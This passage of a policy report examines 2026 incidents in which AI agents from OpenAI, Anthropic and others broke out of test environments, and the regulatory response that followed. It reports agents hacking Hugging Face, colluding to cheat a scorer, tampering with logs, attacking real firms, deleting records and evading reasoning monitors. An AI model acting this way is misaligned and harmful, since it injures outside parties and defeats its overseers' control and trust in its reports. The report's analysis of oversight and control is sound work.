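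Several incidents resembling a laboratory escape came to light between July and October 2026. The most serious involved models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The models were working as agents, meaning they could run programs and take many steps without a person directing each one. In the worst cases, the developers had also switched off the safeguards that block hacking in public versions, to measure everything the models could do.

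### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company's technical report of August 2026 describes a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must find and exploit security flaws. Many of the agents looked for the answers elsewhere instead. On 8 July they reached the internet through an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI ran internally. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a few accounts at other companies.

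Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the test. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, they found that login details in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had reported stolen. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

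OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages in a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring alert led security staff to ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
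- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet within a day.

The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

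The test itself made the problem worse, because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked on a task. Training had rewarded similar behaviour by giving some agents credit for answers they got by breaking out of the intended setup.

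METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheated answers, and some tried to tamper with logs.

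OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which exclude the warning signs of May and June. It could also redact the report, although the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Because the investigators studied the agents, the main evidence for why employees let the tests continue is OpenAI's own account. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents to determine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

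### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

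- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model's written reasoning recognised that the company was real, but the attack continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's login details to get further into its systems.
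- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after its reasoning concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything, so without the review they might never have found out.

The first search also missed a case. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found more test runs that had had internet access. One contained a fourth incident, unnoticed for about seven months, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe as these four. The result should be treated with some caution because Anthropic relied on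 its own models for much of the search, though a team of people could not have read so many records.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models' reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement on 9 September, after researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also reran the incident in which the research model had stopped by itself, and most of the time it continued the attack. The September account also says that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which the July account does not mention.

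### The British test and the October disclosure

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reported another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it exceeded its permissions without leaving a sealed environment. Anthropic said it would study the transcripts itself.

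Anthropic disclosed another group of cases on 9 October, which it judged much less severe than the earlier ones. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a fee or access restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on the company's own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

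On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that a police filter marked the tip as spam and that Anthropic found it only on 28 September, 72 days later. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the police heard from Anthropic in the week of the disclosure and called the delay "unacceptable". The same day the White House said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties.

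### How closely the incidents match an escape

| Incident | Intended barrier | How the barrier failed | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Sealed sandbox | Agents exploited an unknown flaw | 9 days from the break-in until OpenAI identified its agents |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Sealed test environment | Someone had left the internet connected | Up to about three months |
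| Anthropic's fourth case | Sealed test environment | Same error | About seven months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Limits on what the model could do online | The model went beyond them | Institute reported it on 4 August |
| False police tip | Instructions on using live websites | They did not cover forms | 72 days |

The Hugging Face case is the closest match to a laboratory escape. The developer meant to seal the agents in, the barrier had a flaw nobody knew about, and an outsider suffered the harm. Anthropic's four cases are more like CDC's anthrax accident of 2014, when staff wrongly believed the bacteria were dead. Anthropic and Irregular believed the environment was sealed and did not check carefully enough. The cases in the last two rows match less well because the models had permission to use the internet.

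OpenAI's agents repeatedly tested the barrier and shared what they found, whereas a microbe escapes only through a gap it happens to meet. A small flaw is therefore probably more dangerous in an AI sandbox than in a laboratory wall. But AI test runs leave detailed records, so Anthropic could reconstruct the January incident months later. The investigators of Janet Parker's infection had to guess the virus's route from air currents and telephone habits.

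### Containment before July 2026

Incidents before 2026 seem to have changed containment practice very little. The best-known tightening of safeguards followed ordinary testing. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, part of a scale loosely modelled on biosafety levels. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* explains that the safeguards were meant to stop people from using the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The escape attempts it also describes happened in simulations.

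Earlier problems led to better monitoring of training. Anthropic discovered late in the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that the model tended to cheat on tasks, and has since built tools to catch such behaviour. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and started a company-wide security drive, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But the company acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where it relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

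In February 2026 Anthropic had also loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework, which had committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company can rewrite its own policy at any time, so the pauses that followed in the summer were decisions Anthropic made at the time, under a less strict policy than the old one.

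### Pauses and restarts

Both companies stopped some of their work after the incidents. The table gives the main measures in order of date.

| Measure | Began | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks ExploitGym | 20 July | Still blocked in late August |
| Anthropic stops all hacking tests | 23 July | Internal and outside tests running again by 31 August |
| OpenAI stops training and using the prototype behind the attack | 25 July | Model files locked away, late August |
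| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Summer | Most running again by 31 August; some still paused |
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models | Announced 18 August | Lasted two weeks |
| OpenAI pauses other work on its most capable models when they can use tools | After an incident on 20 September | To resume once OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Shelved at the end of September |
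| Anthropic cuts off live internet access for all internal evaluations | Announced 9 October | In force at the announcement |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on models that OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after that run restarted, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

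The September pause followed another containment failure. An agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By then, two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had already begun to tighten its network controls. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a related reason: in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

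The early pauses were short. Anthropic resumed its hacking tests within 39 days, though with new controls. The Axios article *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies had slowed or paused some work but "neither is stopping".

The three autumn measures are the most likely to have lasted into December. Outsiders can directly check only whether GPT-6.1 Astra is still unreleased, because a public release would be obvious. They depend on the companies to disclose whether OpenAI has resumed work on its most capable models or Anthropic has reconnected its evaluations to the internet. Anthropic's cut-off applies only to internal evaluations, but one of the October cases arose when a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work.

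### New monitors and ways to stop a test

OpenAI's plan of August 2026 relies heavily on monitoring the models' written reasoning. Automated monitors look for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security, and alert staff, ideally within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the activity.

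That last rule is probably the most useful change. In June the security staff received the alert, traced it to a test, and let the test continue, so a better alarm alone would not have helped. Under the new rule, staff stop by default and need a reason to continue.

Only part of the plan was in place when OpenAI published it. The company had already removed the compromised software service from its research environment and required stronger sandboxes. It was still developing a tool to halt tests across the company, a system to end a test if nobody responds to the alert, and a scale for deciding which behaviour needs escalation. The report lists these unfinished measures under the heading "Changes made", which makes the plan look more complete than it was.

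OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI built the monitors and tested them already knowing the details of the incident. There is also reason to doubt the estimate because Anthropic ran similar reasoning-based monitors on its own incidents, and they missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's other new tool, which blocks suspicious actions before they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in the company's tests. By 31 August it was running on Anthropic's internal hacking tests.

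Anthropic also wrote rules for the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester first has the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision.
- Someone confirms that each task can be solved, since agents with an impossible task often look for another way.
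- The instructions order the model to stay off the internet, where the old ones merely told it that there was no connection.
- A monitor follows each run and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

Each of these rules responds to something that went wrong at Anthropic or OpenAI. They bind only Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic can enforce them by refusing access to its models. Anthropic says it also follows them internally, but it doesn't name anyone outside the company who checks.

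### Outside evaluators

OpenAI's changes went through its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of the company's own safety leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides further oversight. OpenAI calls the committee independent, but it belongs to the organisation it oversees. METR and Redwood Research had access for six days, so they could study one incident but could not confirm months later that a monitor was still running.

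METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The initial term is eight weeks, so it would have ended in early November if it began on 9 September, when Anthropic announced the agreement, and was not extended. The investigation concerns the four hacking incidents, so it would not by itself verify the internet cut-off that Anthropic announced in October.

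Both companies have also promised a more permanent change, which is to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). The evaluators could check whether the pauses and monitors stay in place, provided the companies let them see the relevant systems and publish what they find. The promise is voluntary, as Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause was.

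## Have governments made stricter rules because of AI incidents?

By the start of December 2026, no government had publicly adopted a binding containment requirement because of an AI incident. American states and the European Union have binding rules for frontier developers, but legislators wrote them before the Hugging Face breach became public in July. Since then, governments have added voluntary commitments, guidance and inquiries, and legislators have introduced many bills, but none of the bills had become law.

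### Rules that came before the incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, so it was in force when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if someone is killed or injured, so the breach did not meet that part of the definition.

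New York had finalised its own AI law, the RAISE Act, by April 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a Mondaq article. Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315 in May 2026 to make the largest AI models more transparent and their developers more accountable, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports.

These laws are fairly mild. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state and international rules through June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Such laws keep a careless company from falling below its competitors' safety standards, but they do little about weaknesses the leading companies share, such as poorly checked test environments.

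Since August 2025, the EU's 2024 AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. On 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI announced its role in the breach, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers. Legislators had set that date two years earlier, so the new power was not a response to the breach. Since the incidents, the EU has maintained that the Act is sufficient. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed some of the Act's other duties, on high-risk uses of AI, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

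### The June order against two Anthropic models

The US government issued one binding order after a specific safety failure, a month before the Hugging Face breach. On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let ordinary users find security flaws and learn how to exploit them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the order restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

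The department lifted the controls before the end of the month. The order applied to a single company and concerned people misusing a model, not a model reaching systems without permission, so it was not a response to an AI containment incident as this report defines one. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, thought the episode showed that the government lacked proper powers. He called export controls "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and complained that officials had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

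### The White House accord and the agency guide

President Trump's administration had chosen a voluntary approach before July. An executive order of 2 June required agencies to set up a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the order explicitly ruled out using the framework for mandatory licensing.

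The administration kept to that approach after the incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that dropped its auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

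The incidents probably contributed to the accord. But it came 17 days after Dario Amodei publicly called for outside evaluators and slower development, and during an uproar over warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord is an agreement among companies that had just been asking for outside checks, so it is weak evidence that the government has imposed any.

In October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a guide to responding to AI incidents. The timing makes a link with the summer's breaches plausible. The guide is not binding, and it deals with incident response, which begins after containment has failed.

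The White House's October requirement that AI companies notify affected parties may not be legally binding. Even if it is, it does not require companies to keep their models contained.

### Four proposals in Congress

Four proposals would go further. Two are House bills introduced on 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The American AI Security Act followed on 10 November, and Anthropic has drafted its own bill.

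| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Penalties | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | Keep the ability to limit or shut down a system; report incidents within 15 days | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports: loss of control and other critical incidents. Emergency orders: imminent catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework; accept outside audits; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an order, and prison if wilful | In committee; one of its two lead sponsors is rewriting it |
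| American AI Security Act | Release or major modification of a covered model | Give the NSA access first and act on its recommendations | None reported | In two House committees |
| Anthropic's draft | Reports: major safety incidents. Halt: near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Test models, publish safety plans and accept outside evaluators | None reported; a federal judge could halt a model | Private draft, not introduced |

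Most of this work began before the July incidents. The posted text of the kill switch bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its agents, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June, according to Reuters' *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* (2026). Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsored the kill switch bill, also had a draft of a separate *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) by 23 June. Anthropic based its bill on a framework it published in June.

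Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in American policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. On this account, those abilities alarmed officials months before anyone knew of AI incidents.

The incidents gave supporters a stronger argument for bills they had already drafted. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the OpenAI breakout when she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act. On 6 August Lieu told CNBC that continuing hacks by AI agents made his bill urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger, and asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal testing programme. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on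 Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links that month's burst of activity mainly to the employees' warnings.

### What the kill switch bill would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system costing more than $100 million in computing to develop and earning them at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off users and shut it down completely. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days.

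The bill's reporting duty and emergency powers both depend on a "covered incident", which means one of four things:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
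- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last item would describe the Hugging Face attack well, but all four count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a structured test of hacking skill, so the breach might fall outside the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* both point out.

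The text supports them. A separate obstacle is that the bill applies to companies through the systems they offer to others, and the model that did most of the hacking was a prototype OpenAI did not intend to release.

The more natural reading of the bill is that it would not cover the breach. It excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing", and the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score on a test. A lawyer could argue that the attack happened outside the test and would be covered, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs for the open internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments.

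CISA could not easily fix this. The bill requires the agency to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, so it might add unreleased prototypes. The bill does not give it the same power over the definition of a covered incident, although Roll Call reported that the agency would decide which incidents counted.

On the same reading, the bill would also not cover the four hacking incidents at Anthropic and the one at the UK AI Security Institute, since all five happened during tests. OpenAI's incident of 20 September is harder to classify because the agent was in training, which may not count as testing. The October case in which an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work is the most likely to be covered.

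There is a sensible reason to exclude tests. Developers deliberately provoke models into lying or resisting shutdown to learn whether they will. If each result were a reportable incident, the company that tested most thoroughly would have the most to report, and might test less. Excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment would protect that work while still requiring developers to report an attack on an outside company.

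Lieu and Moran could not have written the exclusion with the Hugging Face breach in mind. But they introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the exclusion was still in the bill in late November.

The bill's main duty also would not have addressed what went wrong at OpenAI. Its staff could have stopped the test in June but decided not to. An order from the department could have overruled them, but the 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that fails to look for incidents would have nothing to report. OpenAI recognised its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

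### What the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer to covering the July incidents. It lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, and does not require harm or exclude tests. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to a different item, models that deceive their developers. The bill does not define loss of control, but agents that break out of a sealed sandbox and attack another company would be hard to exclude.

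A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department after learning enough to believe it had happened. The deadline would have made little difference for the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI announced a day after recognising the agents as its own. It could have mattered for Anthropic's fourth incident, which the company found in August and disclosed on 9 September.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An order issued quickly on preliminary findings would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. No AI incident in 2026 caused harm on that scale,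 but the Secretary would need to find only a foreseeable risk of it.

The bill's outside checks would probably do more for everyday containment. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the department. The verifier would have access to records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on risks, including those from the company's internal use of its models. It could check whether a monitor the company announced in August was still running in February.

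Even so, the bill does not set a standard for test environments. Each company would write its own safety framework, and the verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were adequate. Anthropic now requires its partners to test a sandbox for leaks before every evaluation, but this would become a legal requirement only if the department wrote it into regulations.

The bill would also limit what governments can do. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The June draft would have overridden state rules for three years, but the FRONTIER Act's override has no end date. The act's emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If a similar case arose, Commerce might then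 be unable to use export controls as it did in June.

Trahan has since changed her position on state laws. In a summary published on 19 November, she proposed keeping those that protect people more and overriding only the weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

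### The NSA review and Anthropic's own bill

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check a model for dangerous hacking and weapons capabilities before its release. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without them if the government missed its deadline. Because the review is tied to release, it might never cover a prototype that a company keeps for its own use, and the company would already have run its own tests before any review.

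Anthropic's draft bill is publicly known only through reports such as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that a catastrophe was foreseeable in the near term. The catastrophe would have to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

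The summer's incidents do not seem to have made this proposal stricter. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's framework called for the government to have legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases, and named AI-accelerated AI development as a fourth kind of catastrophic risk. That risk is missing from the law firm's list of grounds for halting a model. A company subject to the rules also has an interest in a high threshold and a slow procedure, though requiring a judge's approval would protect any developer from a politically motivated shutdown.

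Other members of Congress want victims to be able to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would both allow this, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would go furthest, pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Under the bill, one sign of superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which the agents of July arguably had.

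### The bills after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote, though objections to data centres are often about electricity bills and water rather than runaway agents.

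The new Congress begins in January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants a vote on the kill switch bill before that. House Democrats have elected him chairman of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House, so he will be better placed to press for the bill next year. According to Crowell & Moring, Congress may also restrict exports of AI chips before the session ends.

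A bill normally needs sixty votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. In September he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, said Congress should "not smother American innovation". A bill on audits and reporting has the best chance, because several of the bills have Republican co-sponsors and six companies have agreed in principle to outside audits. Trump is more likely to veto a power to shut models down.

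House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. It has no legal powers.

### Official inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed on 30 September (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the disclosure cannot have caused it. The FTC could still use its existing powers against a developer that published safety commitments and ignored them, since this might count as deceiving customers.

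Hawley opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI in September in direct response to the Hugging Face breach. The EU has sent information requests to developers and can use what it learns to enforce the AI Act without passing new legislation. Australia's parliament has held a hearing, which can put company executives on record but cannot bind them. None of these inquiries had publicly led to a penalty or a new containment rule by the start of December.

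## How does the response to AI incidents compare with the response to the laboratory accidents?

At the start of December 2026, just over four months had passed since OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Four months after Janet Parker's diagnosis, Britain had no new law either, but ministers had just received an independent report. Four months after the CDC's anthrax accident, the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research.

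### The five tests side by side

| Test | Birmingham, 1978 | CDC, 2014 | AI incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule binding? | Yes: compulsory notification, 1981 | Yes: the funding pause, 2014, and the inactivation rules, 2017 | No: company policies, a voluntary accord and official guidance |
| Does it reach others? | Yes: nearly every laboratory holding the listed pathogens | Yes: all registered laboratories; the pause reached only federally funded work | Partly: six companies signed the accord, and Anthropic's rules cover its outside testers |
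| Does someone independent check? | Yes: HSE, though without the promised licences | Partly: CDC helps to enforce the rules that cover its own laboratories | Barely: investigators had short-term access, and permanent evaluators are still a promise |
| Did it last? | Yes, inside broader regulations | The inactivation rules did; the pause ended in 2017 | Too early to tell, though several pauses ended within weeks |
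| Did it need the accident? | For its timing, by 14 years at most | Largely, for both measures | The companies' changes did; the main bills were already in draft |

OpenAI now tells staff to pause a test unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This strict rule might have stopped the July attack, but OpenAI can drop it at any time, and it does not apply to anyone else.

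Other developers have shown the same weakness. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company after a similar testing error, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a sandbox and copied test answers from the internet. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*.

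### The responses on the same clock

The clock in each column starts when doctors or officials identified the accident, or when the company announced its role.

| Step | Birmingham, from August 1978 | CDC, from June 2014 | OpenAI, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First restriction of any kind | 1 day | Within days | 1 day before the announcement |
| First restriction from an outside authority | 1 day | Within a month | None after 4 months |
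| Independent report | 4 months to reach ministers, 23 to official publication | Weeks for agriculture department inspectors, 21 months for GAO | About 1 month |
| Binding rule | 28 to 40 months | 4 months for the funding pause, 31 for the inactivation rules | None after 4 months |

OpenAI quickly blocked the test, and METR and Redwood Research reported on its agents faster than Shooter reported on Birmingham. But Shooter's investigation was more thorough. His team worked for the government, went through the laboratory's records and questioned its staff. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI and studied a period that OpenAI had chosen.

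On 30 July the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published an open letter urging the Trump administration to investigate the breach with the help of independent auditors. The signatories argued that the government had only limited knowledge of what the most advanced models can do. The FTC and Senator Hawley are investigating OpenAI, but as far as is publicly known, no government has appointed a team like Shooter's to establish what happened and publish its findings.

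The largest difference, shown in the second row, is who decided to stop the work. The authorities ordered Bedson's laboratory to close the day after he identified the virus. CDC closed its anthrax laboratory itself, but the agriculture department then used its own powers to back the closure. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart it.

The lack of casualties does not by itself explain the weaker response to AI incidents. CDC's mistakes made nobody ill, yet the government halted funding within four months. The inactivation rules came about as quickly as Britain's notification law, which followed a death. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, calls the AI incidents so far relatively minor but warns that an attack on important infrastructure could be serious, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international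 AI safety body*. Officials reasoned similarly in 2014, when they applied the lesson of a harmless anthrax accident to viruses that might start a pandemic. They also had the advantage that critics had spent nearly three years making the case against the ferret studies and that the government was paying for the research.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

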